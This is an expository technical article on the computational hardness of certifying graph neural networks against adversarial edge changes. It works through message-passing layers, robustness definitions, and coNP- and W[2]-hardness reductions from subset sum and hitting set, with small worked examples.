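# The computational hardness of certifying graph neural networks

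## Graph neural networks, robustness questions and complexity classes

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, made up of nodes, edges between pairs of nodes, and a list of numbers, called features, for each node. In *Graph Neural Networks*, Günnemann lists molecular property prediction, cancer classification and fraud detection among the uses of GNNs, and concludes from the research on attacks that standard GNNs with standard training are not robust. Certifying a GNN means proving that no change from a stated set, such as adding a few edges, alters its answer. The difficulty depends on what the attacker may change and how the network works, and ranges from problems with fast algorithms to problems that no algorithm can solve.

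A social platform can train a GNN to label accounts real or fake, treating accounts as nodes and friendships as edges. Links are useful evidence because, as Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) point out in *Graph-based Fake Account Detection*, a fake account controls its own profile and posts, but a friendship needs the other side's consent. The owner of an account labelled fake might still persuade two or three real users to accept a request, and the new links could flip the label. Trying a few combinations of friends settles whether this can happen only if one of them works. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, stress that a failed search for an attack does not imply robustness. To establish robustness, the platform needs an answer that covers every small set of links.

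### One layer by hand

Most GNNs in the certification literature are message-passing networks. In each layer every node combines its own vector with an aggregate of its neighbours' vectors. Liu and colleagues write layer $k$ as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_1^{(k)} h_v^{(k-1)} + W_2^{(k)}\,\mathrm{aggr}\{\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\} + b^{(k)}\right).$$

$h_v^{(0)}$ is the feature vector of node $v$, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The aggregation is a sum, a mean or a maximum, and the double braces denote a multiset, which keeps repeated vectors. ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. Training fixes the matrices $W_1, W_2$ and the vector $b$, which all nodes share. After $K$ layers, a node's vector depends on the nodes and edges within $K$ steps of it, so an attacker can change the prediction for a node without modifying the node itself.

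This example applies one layer to four invented accounts, A, B, C and D, with invented weights. Each account has a single feature, a reputation score, and the friendships are A–C, A–D and B–C. The aggregation is a sum, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are both the column $(1, -1)$, and $b$ is zero. If $s$ is the sum of an account's own feature and those of its neighbours, the layer outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ as the score for "real" and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$ as the score for "fake".

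| Account | Own feature | Neighbours' features | $s$ | Output (real, fake) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | C: 2, D: −3 | −4 | (0, 4) | fake |
| B | 5 | C: 2 | 7 | (7, 0) | real |
| C | 2 | A: −3, B: 5 | 4 | (4, 0) | real |
| D | −3 | A: −3 | −6 | (0, 6) | fake |

If A unfriends D, its sum rises to −1 and the label stays "fake". If A instead gets B to accept a friend request, the sum becomes 1, the output is (1, 0), and A passes as real.

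Everything so far has been node classification, which gives each node a label. A graph classifier gives one label to the whole graph, so it needs a readout, a step that aggregates over all nodes. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2025) illustrates the difference with the questions of whether to recommend a particular person (a node) and whether a molecule is toxic (a graph). The four outputs above add up to (11, 10), so a sum readout would classify this network of accounts as real by a margin of one.

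### The robustness question

Three quantities describe what the attacker may do to the edge set $E$. The fragile edges $F$ are the pairs of nodes whose edge the attacker may add or delete. The global budget $\Delta$ limits the changes in the whole graph, and the local budget $\delta_v$ limits the changes at node $v$. The allowed graphs, in the definition of Liu and colleagues, are those whose edge set $E'$ satisfies

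- $E \setminus F \subseteq E' \subseteq E \cup F$ (nothing outside $F$ changes);
- $|E \setminus E'| + |E' \setminus E| \le \Delta$ (deletions plus additions stay within the global budget);
- $|N(v) \setminus N'(v)| + |N'(v) \setminus N(v)| \le \delta_v$ for every node $v$, where $N'(v)$ is the new neighbour set.

Liu and colleagues also let every feature vary within an interval. In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) fix the features and vary only the edges. If $F = E$, the attacker can only delete edges.

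The network is robust at a node if its label there is the same in every allowed graph. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, turn this into a minimisation. For the predicted class $c^*$ and a rival class $c$, the worst-case margin is

$$m(c^*, c) = \min_{G'\ \text{allowed}}\ \big(f_{c^*}(G') - f_c(G')\big),$$

where $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. A positive margin against every rival is a proof of robustness, and any allowed graph with a negative margin is an attack. (Papers differ on ties. Liu and colleagues count a tie as a failure, Lu and colleagues do not.)

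Whether a label is robust depends on the attacker model as well as the network. For account A, the margin of "fake" over "real" starts at 4. With deletions only, the attacker can at worst remove D, leaving a margin of 1, so A's label is safe under any budget. If the pair A–B is added to $F$, a budget of one is enough to push the margin to −1.

Budgets are used partly for convenience. A measure such as graph edit distance would better capture what it means for two graphs to be almost the same, but Günnemann notes that this distance is itself NP-hard to compute. Budgets also have to be small for the question to make sense. Hojny and colleagues observe that with a large enough budget, the attacked graph could be any graph.

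### Many candidates do not make a hard problem

Suppose there are 5,000 fragile edges and the attacker may change ten. There are about $2.7 \times 10^{30}$ ways to choose the ten, and a machine that tested a billion graphs a second would need about 85 trillion years to check them all. The size of this search does not by itself show that the problem is intractable.

The reason comes from an elementary derivation, not a published theorem. In a one-layer network with sum aggregation, like the one above, each changed link shifts the target's margin by a fixed amount, regardless of which other links change. Sorting the 5,000 shifts and taking the ten most harmful (fewer, if fewer than ten do harm) therefore gives the exact optimum over all $2.7 \times 10^{30}$ candidates, in a fraction of a second on a laptop. Hojny and colleagues use the same method inside larger networks: to bound a single node's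 next value from below, they pick the smallest negative terms up to the local budget. For a class of models related to Google's PageRank, *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) also computes certificates efficiently, and exactly under many attacker models.

Sorting fails once changes interact. In a two-layer network, one deletion may push a neighbour's value below zero, and ReLU then sets it to zero. Another deletion that would lower the value further has no effect, so the harm done by changing a link depends on which other links changed. Showing that every other efficient algorithm also fails takes a different kind of argument.

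### Reductions, NP and coNP

The argument is a reduction, which is a fast translation of every instance of problem X into an instance of problem Y with the same yes-or-no answer. If X reduces to Y, a fast algorithm for Y also gives a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X.

A textbook example translates subset sum into partition. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up to a target $t$. Partition is the problem of deciding whether a list can be split into two parts with equal totals. The translation adds one number, $|S - 2t|$, to the list, where $S$ is the list's original total. For the list 3, 5, 8, 9 and target 12, the total is 25 and the extra number is 1. The new list splits into 3 + 9 + 1 and 5 + 8, and the part with the 1 contains the subset that adds up to 12. For every list and target, the new list can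 be split evenly exactly when some subset of the original list adds up to the target, so partition is at least as hard as subset sum.

A proof that GNN robustness is hard has to start from a known hard problem and translate it into a graph and a network. Many papers translate in the opposite direction, from robustness into integer programming. This is easy to mistake for a hardness proof because integer programming is known to be hard, but it shows only that integer programming is at least as hard as robustness.

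An algorithm is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows at most like a fixed power of the input length. The class NP contains the problems whose yes answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether an attack exists is in NP because the list of changed edges is such a proof. A computer can check it by applying the changes, running the network and looking at the label. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Subset sum is NP-complete. No NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which few theorists believe.

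Certification is the opposite problem, deciding whether no attack exists. Problems like this, whose "no" answers have short proofs, form the class coNP. An algorithm that always solves one problem correctly also solves the other if its output is flipped, which may be why papers use the labels loosely. Lu and colleagues call robustness under edge changes NP-complete in their main text but prove it coNP-complete in their appendix. The distinction still matters in practice. Unless NP = coNP, which is also thought unlikely, a coNP-complete problem has "yes" instances with no short proof, so some robust networks would have no short certificate of their robustness.

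### Two refinements: large numbers and small budgets

Subset sum is hard only when its numbers are huge. For 50 numbers and a target of 10,000, a table of the reachable totals has half a million entries, which a computer can fill in almost instantly. With hundred-digit numbers, the table would need more columns than there are atoms in the observable universe. A problem is called weakly NP-hard when its known hardness depends on such large numbers, and strongly NP-hard when it stays hard even if every number is small (polynomial in the size of the input). In a GNN, the numbers are weights and features. A hardness proof that needs hundred-digit features has little bearing on a network that runs on 32-bit arithmetic, whereas a proof of strong NP-hardness doesn't depend on such large numbers. A reduction from subset sum by itself establishes only weak NP-hardness.

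The other refinement concerns the budget $k$. Trying all sets of $k$ edges out of $n$ takes roughly $n^k$ steps, which is polynomial for each fixed $k$ but impractical for $n = 5{,}000$ and $k = 10$. A running time like $2^k \cdot n$ is exponential only in the budget and takes about five million steps for the same values. Some problems allow this, such as finding $k$ nodes that touch every edge of a graph. An algorithm can pick any edge that is not yet touched. One of its two ends has to be in the set, so the algorithm tries both and repeats, at most $k$ times, which gives at most $2^k$ branches.

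Other problems seem not to allow it. Finding $k$ nodes that all link to one another is W[1]-hard, and finding $k$ nodes that together neighbour all the others is W[2]-hard. Both labels mean that theorists expect no algorithm to confine the exponential part of its running time to $k$. Hardness depends on the chosen parameter, so a certification problem can be hard when parameterized by the budget and easy when parameterized by, say, the number of changeable nodes.

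PSPACE and NEXPTIME are further up the scale. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and NEXPTIME contains those whose yes answers have proofs that can be checked in exponential time. Undecidable problems cannot be solved by any algorithm.

### What hardness leaves open about ordinary graphs

NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem correctly on every input. The hard inputs may be artificial, with weights constructed for the proof that no training run would produce. NP-hardness also concerns how running time grows with input size, so it implies nothing definite about a neighbourhood of forty nodes. Claims about typical instances need a probability distribution over instances and a separate proof, as in cryptography, where worst-case hardness is not enough to make a cipher secure.

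The search procedure of Lu and colleagues may need up to $2^m$ steps for $m$ fragile edges. They ran it with four-layer, sum-aggregation networks on Cora, a standard citation graph with 2,708 papers as nodes, to find how many changes each node's label withstands. It still finished on all but 17 nodes with a limit of 600 seconds. This result does not refute the hardness theorem, and the procedure may be slower on deeper networks or on graphs that an adversary helped shape.

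### Three questions that share the name "verification"

Papers with nearly interchangeable titles answer different questions, and their complexity results do not transfer from one to another.

So far, the question has been about a trained network and one given graph with allowed changes. Günnemann calls attacks in this setting evasion. If the set of allowed edge changes is finite, the question is trivially decidable, because one could in principle test them all.

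Poisoning moves the change to before training. The attacker alters the training set (labels, edges or features), the network learns from the altered data, and only then does the prediction come out. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, write the attack on labels as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\tilde y}\ L_{\text{att}}(\theta, \tilde y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde y \in \mathcal{A}(y),\ \ \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} L(\theta', \tilde y).$$

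The attacker picks labels $\tilde y$ from the allowed set $\mathcal{A}(y)$ to minimise an attack loss $L_{\text{att}}$. Training on those labels gives the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the training loss $L$, and the attack loss is evaluated at these parameters, so checking one candidate means retraining the network. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) cites a 1985 result by Jeroslow that such two-level problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear.

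Poisoning is a natural threat for graphs because a GNN often trains on the same graph whose remaining nodes it then labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues give an example on the Karate Club, a small social network, in which flipping a single label cuts the accuracy of a common GNN by 50%. Certificates against poisoning have nonetheless lagged behind, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes the area as largely underexplored.

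The remaining question, which no longer involves a given graph, is whether the network produces a forbidden output on any graph of any size. A platform might want a guarantee that no account with a spotless record and fewer than five friends ever gets the label "fake", in this year's network of accounts or any future one. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, study this as reachability, the problem of whether some valid input leads to a specified output. They note that robustness is the same problem with the output condition negated and the answer flipped. But the set of inputs is now infinite, so they cannot all be tested, even in principle. Sälzer and Lange prove that the question is undecidable for graph classifiers over graphs of unbounded size.

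### Exact methods, incomplete methods and relaxations

Given enough time, an exact method either proves robustness or returns a successful attack. An incomplete method gives only valid proofs but may end without deciding either way. Any attack attempt gives an upper bound on the worst-case (minimum) margin, an incomplete method gives a lower bound, and an exact method finds the minimum itself. Sabanayagam and colleagues make a good case for using exact methods to compare architectures, despite the extra computation. The looseness of an incomplete certificate varies from model to model, so a worse score may reflect a looser bound rather than a less robust network.

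The usual exact route is a mixed-integer program: a linear objective under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For account A, let $z_{AB}$, $z_{AC}$ and $z_{AD}$ be 1 if the attacker changes that link and 0 otherwise. The program is to minimise $4 + 2z_{AC} - 3z_{AD} - 5z_{AB}$ subject to $z_{AB} + z_{AC} + z_{AD} \le \Delta$. Deeper networks need ReLU inside the program, and ReLU is not linear. Hojny and colleagues use a standard encoding with an on/off variable $\sigma \in \{0, 1\}$. If the input $y$ lies between known bounds $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ is equivalent to

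$$x \ge 0, \quad x \ge y, \quad x \le y - l(1 - \sigma), \quad x \le u\sigma.$$

With $\sigma = 0$ the last inequality forces $x$ to zero. With $\sigma = 1$ the third one forces $x = y$.

A relaxation makes the problem easier by enlarging the set of possibilities. Its minimum cannot be higher than the true minimum, so a positive result still counts as a proof. The most common relaxation lets whole-number variables take fractional values. For example, take $l = -3$, $u = 5$ and $y = 1$. The true output is 1, but with the fractional value $\sigma = 0.5$ the constraints allow $x$ to be as high as 2.5. These errors add up from layer to layer.

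Relaxations can also ignore that two nodes share a link. In the sum readout example, the four accounts were classified as real by a margin of 1. Suppose the attacker can delete at most one of the links A–C and A–D. Deleting A–C raises the margin to 2 and deleting A–D raises it to 7, so the worst case is the original margin of 1 and the label is safe. A relaxation that bounds each account separately gives a different result. A's lowest score is −6, which occurs when A–C is deleted, but C's lowest score is 4, which occurs when A–C is kept. With B at 7 and D at −6, the total is −1. No real graph gives this total, because A–C would have to be both deleted and kept. A method that relies on this bound therefore cannot decide the case, even though the label is robust.

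Solvers recover an exact answer by branching. They fix one binary variable at 0 and then at 1, solve the relaxation again in each branch, and discard every branch whose bound is already positive. Solvers can discard most branches early when the bounds are tight, but with loose bounds the number of branches can double with every variable.

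## Adding or deleting edges in a message-passing network

Certifying a label against edge changes is coNP-complete even for one small network that is fixed across all instances. Lu and colleagues prove this in an appendix for a two-layer network with sum aggregation, following earlier proofs for ordinary feedforward networks. Their reduction is from subset sum, so by itself it establishes only weak hardness, and it uses a budget that grows with the graph. Robustness might therefore still be easy to certify when the features are small numbers or the attacker can change only three edges. A reduction from hitting set shows that small numbers do not help in general and that small budgets help only to a limited extent.

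### Subset sum as a graph

The reduction turns a subset-sum instance, with numbers $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a positive target $t$, into a star. At the centre is the node $v$ whose label is at stake, with feature 0. Around it are $n$ nodes with features $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and one more node with feature $-t$, and each of these $n+1$ nodes has an edge pointing to $v$. The attacker may delete any of these edges but cannot add any, and the global budget is $n$. (Lu and colleagues work with directed graphs, in which a node aggregates over incoming edges only. Direction makes no difference to this proof.)

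Let $a$ be the sum of the features of the neighbours that $v$ still has after the attack. The two layers compute

$$h_v^{(1)} = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)\big), \qquad h_v^{(2)} = \big(\tfrac12,\ \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)\big) = \big(\tfrac12,\ |a|\big).$$

The last step works because one of $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$ is always 0 and the other is $|a|$. Since the features are whole numbers, $|a|$ is either 0 or at least 1, so it never equals $\tfrac12$. Node $v$ gets class 1 if $a = 0$ and class 2 otherwise.

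If the numbers are 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 12, the four neighbours have features 3, 5, 9 and −12. Before the attack, $a = 5$, so $v$ has class 2. The table lists every way to delete edges while keeping the edge from the negative node, for targets 12 and 13.

| Numbers still linked to $v$ | Deletions | $a$, target 12 | Class | $a$, target 13 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 9 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
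| 3, 5 | 1 | −4 | 2 | −5 | 2 |
| 3, 9 | 1 | 0 | **1** | −1 | 2 |
| 5, 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −9 | 2 | −10 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | −7 | 2 | −8 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | −3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| none | 3 | −12 | 2 | −13 | 2 |

For target 12, deleting the neighbour with feature 5 leaves 3 + 9 − 12 = 0 and flips the class. For target 13, no row gives 0. If the attacker deletes the edge from the negative node, the remaining features are all positive, so $a$ is positive as long as any edge is left. The label is therefore robust for target 13.

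In general, if some of the numbers add up to $t$, the attacker can delete the edges of all the others, which makes $a = 0$ and flips the class. This takes at most $n - 1$ deletions, because at least one number is in the solution. Conversely, suppose an allowed attack makes $a = 0$. The budget of $n$ leaves at least one edge in place. The edge from the negative node must remain, since otherwise $a$ would be a sum of positive numbers. The numbers still linked to $v$ must therefore add up to $t$ to cancel the $-t$.

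The budget has to be $n$, one less than the number of edges, because a sum over no neighbours is 0. An attacker who could delete all $n + 1$ edges would put $v$ in class 1 for every list and every target, so the label would no longer depend on whether subset sum has a solution. In the example with target 13, deleting all four edges is the only way to reach $a = 0$.

Since robustness is in coNP, the reduction shows that deciding it is coNP-complete. Only the graph and its features encode the instance. The network's weights are the same for every list and target, so preprocessing the network cannot make certification run in polynomial time unless P = NP.

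The appendix is imprecise in two places, but neither affects the theorem. Lu and colleagues infer from the numbers being positive that $v$ has class 2 before the attack, but this also requires that the whole list does not add up to $t$. For the list 3, 9 with target 12, $a$ is 0 from the start and $v$ already has class 1. Under their definition, a node is robust for a class if it keeps that class in every allowed graph, so $v$ is not robust for class 2, which agrees with the "yes" answer to subset sum. They also state the equivalence for robustness with class 1, although the argument is about class 2.

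### Mean and max aggregation

With mean aggregation, the same network would allow false attacks. For target 13, deleting the neighbour with feature 5 leaves 3, 9 and −13, whose sum is −1 and whose mean is −1/3. The absolute value of this mean is less than 1/2, so $v$ would move to class 1 although no subset adds up to 13. Lu and colleagues fix this by multiplying every feature by $n + 1$. The remaining features become 12, 36 and −52, and the absolute value of their mean is 4/3. In general, a nonzero sum now has absolute value at least $n + 1$, and at most $n + 1$ neighbours remain, so the mean has absolute value at least 1. The network is again the same for all instances.

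Max aggregation can't add numbers, so Lu and colleagues give each number its own coordinate. Each feature vector has length $n+1$. The node for $s_i$ has $s_i$ in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and the node for the target has $t$ in the last position and zeros elsewhere. For the numbers 3, 5 and 9 with target 12, deleting the second neighbour leaves $(3, 0, 0, 0)$, $(0, 0, 9, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0, 12)$, whose coordinate-wise maximum is $(3, 0, 9, 12)$. The next layer subtracts the last entry from the sum of the others, and the rest of the computation is as before. The attacker cannot delete the edge from the target's node, so at least one neighbour always remains.

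This proof requires a third layer and a width of $n + 1$, so the network grows with the instance. It therefore does not settle whether a max network of fixed size can be hard to certify.

### Why sorting fails, and when tables and enumeration work

The two-layer network of Lu and colleagues differs from an easy one by a single sign. Its first layer could be the reputation layer from the example with the four accounts, since $v$ has feature 0 and contributes nothing. In that example, the margin was the difference of the two outputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a) = a$, and sorting finds the lowest possible $a$. Lu and colleagues' network adds the outputs instead, which gives $|a|$. The attacker has to make $a$ exactly 0, and a deletion that brings $a$ closer to 0 may push it past 0 after other deletions, so sorting no longer works.

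If the features are small whole numbers, dynamic programming still solves these instances quickly. Let $f_1, f_2, \dots$ be the features of the neighbours, and let $D_j(x)$ be the fewest deletions among the first $j$ edges that leave a total of $x$. The algorithm starts with $D_0(0) = 0$ and all other entries infinite, and then computes

$$D_j(x) = \min\big\{\, D_{j-1}(x - f_j),\ \ D_{j-1}(x) + 1 \,\big\}.$$

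The first option keeps edge $j$ and the second deletes it. For the features 3, 5, 9 and −12, the final value is $D_4(0) = 1$, so one deletion suffices. If −12 is replaced with −13, the final value is $D_4(0) = 4$, which exceeds the budget of three. For mean aggregation, the table can also record how many edges are left.

As with subset sum, the table becomes unmanageable only when the numbers are huge, but the features of real networks are often just word indicators or normalised measurements.

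A constant budget also removes the hardness, however large the numbers are, because a verifier can run the network on every possible attack. With 5,000 fragile edges, there are about 12.5 million attacks to test for a budget of two and about 21 billion for a budget of three. The subset-sum reduction makes this enumeration impractical by letting the budget grow with the list, but it doesn't show how fast the running time has to grow with the budget.

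Replacing the global budget with a local one does not by itself make message-passing networks easy to certify. All the fragile edges end at $v$, so a local budget of $n$ at $v$ allows exactly the same attacks as a global budget of $n$. This is true whether each node has its own local budget, as in the definition of Liu and colleagues, or the same one applies to every node, as in that of Lu and colleagues. But a limit of $n$ changes is hardly a restriction at a node with $n+1$ edges, and this argument leaves open whether a limit of one or two changes per node would help.

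### A reduction with small numbers

Hitting set is the problem of deciding whether one can choose at most $k$ elements so that every set in a given family contains at least one of them. The following reduction from hitting set to robustness is an original derivation, not a published theorem.

The graph has a source node with feature 1. It also has one node for each element, one for each set, and the target $v$, all with feature 0. Each element node has an edge to every set that contains the element, and each set node has an edge to $v$. These edges are permanent. The fragile edges run from the source to the element nodes. None is present at the start, and the attacker may add up to $k$ of them. Adding an edge to an element node corresponds to choosing that element.

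In the social platform example, the set nodes are contacts of $v$. Each contact counts as suspicious until one of its own contacts is linked to a trusted account. The attacker wants to clear all of $v$'s contacts with as few new links as possible.

The network has three layers. Writing $\mathrm{aggr}$ for the sum or maximum over incoming neighbours (and 0 if there are none), every node $x$ computes

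$$h_x^{(1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{aggr}\, h^{(0)}\big), \qquad h_x^{(2)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{aggr}\, h^{(1)}\big), \qquad h_x^{(3)} = \big(\tfrac12,\ \mathrm{aggr}\, h^{(2)}\big).$$

After the first layer, an element node has the value 1 if the attacker chose it and 0 otherwise. In the second layer, a set node with no chosen element gets $1 - 0 = 1$. A set node with at least one chosen element gets 0, because the aggregate is at least 1 and ReLU replaces any negative result with 0. In the third layer, $v$ aggregates these values. Sum aggregation gives the number of sets that are not hit, and max aggregation gives 1 if there is any such set. Node $v$ has class 2 if at least one set is not hit, and class 1 if the chosen elements hit every set. An attack with at most $k$ added edges therefore exists exactly when there is a hitting set of size at most $k$.

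For the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, the computation gives the following values.

| Elements chosen | Sum aggregate at the three sets | After layer 2 | Second score of $v$ (sum) | Second score of $v$ (max) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
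| 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

Under max aggregation, the only change at the sets is that the 2 in the last row becomes a 1, and layer 2 turns both values into 0. No single element meets all three sets, so the label is robust at budget 1. It is not robust at budget 2, because the pairs {2,3}, {1,3} and {2,4} each meet all three sets.

Every feature in this construction is 0 or 1, and the network has five nonzero parameters, none larger than 1 in absolute value. Certification is therefore hard even with small numbers and a fixed network. In the terms used for subset sum, it is strongly coNP-hard for this one network, with either sum or max aggregation.

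Unlike a deletion in the subset-sum graph, which can overshoot, an added edge in the hitting-set graph never hurts the attacker, who would add every edge if the budget were unlimited. The problem is hard because the edges' effects overlap. Under sum aggregation, adding element 2 or element 3 alone reduces the second score by 2, but adding both reduces it by only 3. The table of totals doesn't help here because the label depends on a separate aggregate at every set node. A table that records which sets the attacker has already hit works, but it can need $2^m$ entries for $m$ sets, which is manageable for the three sets above but impractical for a hundred.

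The construction also works without modification on undirected graphs, because the extra neighbours that each relevant node gains contribute only zeros. A small change adapts it to an attacker who can only delete edges. All the source's edges are present at the start, and the first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{aggr}\, h^{(0)})$, so an element node gets the value 1 when its edge is deleted. This version needs directed graphs. Lu and colleagues ran their node-classification experiments in this setting, on directed graphs with deletions only.

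With mean aggregation, a set with one chosen element out of two would get $1 - \tfrac12$ instead of 0. Giving the source the feature $n$, the number of elements, solves this, because the mean at a set that has been hit is then at least 1. The threshold at $v$ also has to drop from $\tfrac12$ to $1/(2m)$, because a single remaining set out of $m$ contributes only $1/m$ to the mean there. Node $v$ can carry this threshold as a second feature and pass it unchanged through the first two layers. These changes keep the network fixed and the numbers small.

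### Related proofs in the literature

The closest published argument is about explaining predictions. In *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity*, Verma, Medya and colleagues (2023) look for the fewest edge changes that alter a node's label, which is the same task as finding the smallest attack. They prove it NP-hard by a reduction from set cover, which is hitting set with sets and elements swapped. In their graph, the attacker links a node to set nodes, and the node's label flips when it can reach every element through at least one of them.

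The proof by Verma and colleagues assumes a GNN that tests whether all items are reachable, but gives no weights for one. This leaves a gap if the result is meant to cover message-passing networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed width. An item that no chosen set contains has no path to the node, so the node receives no message showing that the item is missing. The network would have to count the distinct items that do have a path, and a plain sum counts an item twice if two chosen sets contain it. The hitting-set graph avoids this problem because each set node is permanently linked to $v$ and sends a signal until the attacker hits it. Verma and colleagues also make no claim about the budget as a parameter.

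*Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Sharma, Verma and colleagues, 2021) also uses a reduction from set cover, but for an attacker who does not know the network. This attacker tries to change the target's neighbourhood as much as possible, measured by how little the old and new sets of nearby nodes overlap. The paper shows that maximising this distortion is NP-hard even for neighbourhoods of two steps. However, distortion is only a proxy for the attacker's real goal. A network may be easy to fool without maximal distortion, or may give the target the same label despite it, so the hardness result does not carry over to certification.

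### The budget as a parameter

With $n$ fragile edges and a budget of $k$, there are roughly $n^k$ attacks to enumerate. The alternative would be a fixed-parameter algorithm. *Backdoors into Heterogeneous Classes of SAT and CSP* (2015) defines this as an algorithm with running time $f(k)\, n^c$, where $f can be any computable function and the constant $c$ does not depend on $k$. Such an algorithm could help in practice because budgets are often small. Lu and colleagues computed how many deletions each node's label withstands on five benchmark graphs, and no finite value was above 11. But even with 100 fragile edges, there are about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ ways to choose 11 of them.

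The hitting-set reduction makes such an algorithm unlikely. *Backdoors for Quantified Boolean Formulas* (2026) defines a problem as W[2]-hard if hitting set, parameterized by solution size, reduces to it in a way that keeps the new parameter bounded by a function of the old one. The reduction here meets this condition because a hitting set of size $k$ corresponds to an attack with $k$ edges. Finding an attack on the fixed three-layer network is therefore W[2]-hard in the budget, and certification is no easier. The subset-sum reduction does not establish this because its budget is $n$, not a function of some smaller parameter of the original problem.

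The strong exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger assumption, gives a sharper limit. It implies that no algorithm can decide the satisfiability of logical formulas with $n$ variables in time $2^{cn}$ for any $c < 1$. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Weak Backdoor Set Detection* (2013) shows that, if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm solves hitting set in time $O(n^{k-\varepsilon})$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$, even on instances with no more sets than elements. The corresponding graphs have at most $2n + 2$ nodes, so a faster certification algorithm would also give a faster algorithm for hitting set. Under the hypothesis, enumeration is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case, apart from the time spent running the network on each candidate.

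Hitting set is easier if each set is small. *Backdoors for Quantified Boolean Formulas* gives a running time of $O(d^k\, |\mathcal{F}|\, d)$, where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of sets and $d$ is the size of the largest one. The branching algorithm for finding nodes that touch every edge extends to this case. It picks any unhit set and tries each of its at most $d$ elements in turn. For the three sets above and $k = 2$, it might start with {1,2} and try element 1, then move to {2,3}, which is still unhit. Adding element 2 would use up the budget and leave {3,4} unhit, but adding element 3 instead hits both remaining sets and completes the attack.

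On the hitting-set graphs, $d$ is the largest number of element nodes that feed into one set node. If $d = 2$, the problem is the same as finding $k$ nodes that touch every edge of a graph. This is still NP-hard, but a search with a budget of 10 needs at most 1,024 branches, however many fragile edges there are. With $d = 20$, the bound rises to about $10^{13}$. Networks in which the attackable nodes near the target have few neighbours may therefore be much easier to certify than the W[2]-hardness result suggests. But the branching argument relies on the particular weights of this network, so it does not apply to an arbitrary trained GNN.

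Approximation helps only to a limited extent. *Lossy Kernelization* (2016) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a hitting set larger than the smallest one by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of sets. An attacker can use it to find a reasonably small attack on the hitting-set graphs. However, there can be far more sets than elements. In terms of the number of elements $n$, the paper shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for any $c < 1$, unless formula satisfiability has algorithms somewhat faster than exponential. This factor eventually exceeds every fixed power of $\log n$. A platform that finds an attack with forty links therefore cannot generally conclude that no attack with four exists, even if it uses the best polynomial-time search method.

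### Small local budgets without a global one

The hitting-set reduction depends on a global budget. Each element node has only one fragile edge, so a local budget of one would let the attacker add all of these edges and hit every set. Together with the subset-sum result, this leaves open the possibility that certification is easy when the numbers are small and the only limit is a small number of changes per node. For PageRank-based models, purely local budgets make exact certification tractable.

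A variation on the hitting-set graph shows that they do not for message-passing networks. This derivation is also original, and it starts from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$". Each variable has a node with one addable edge from the source, and the variable counts as true if that edge is present. The first layer therefore gives the variable node the value 1 or 0.

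Each variable node has edges to two condition nodes, one for "$x$" and one for "not $x$". Both have a flag feature, which is 0 for "$x$" and 1 for "not $x$". In the second layer, they compute $|x - \text{flag}|$ with the same pair of ReLUs as the subset-sum network, which gives $x$ for the first node and $1 - x$ for the second. Each condition node has edges to the clauses in which it occurs. The clause nodes and the target $v$ then work as the set nodes and the target did before, in the third and fourth layers. A clause node has the value 0 if at least one of its conditions is true, and $v$ moves to class 1 when every clause is satisfied.

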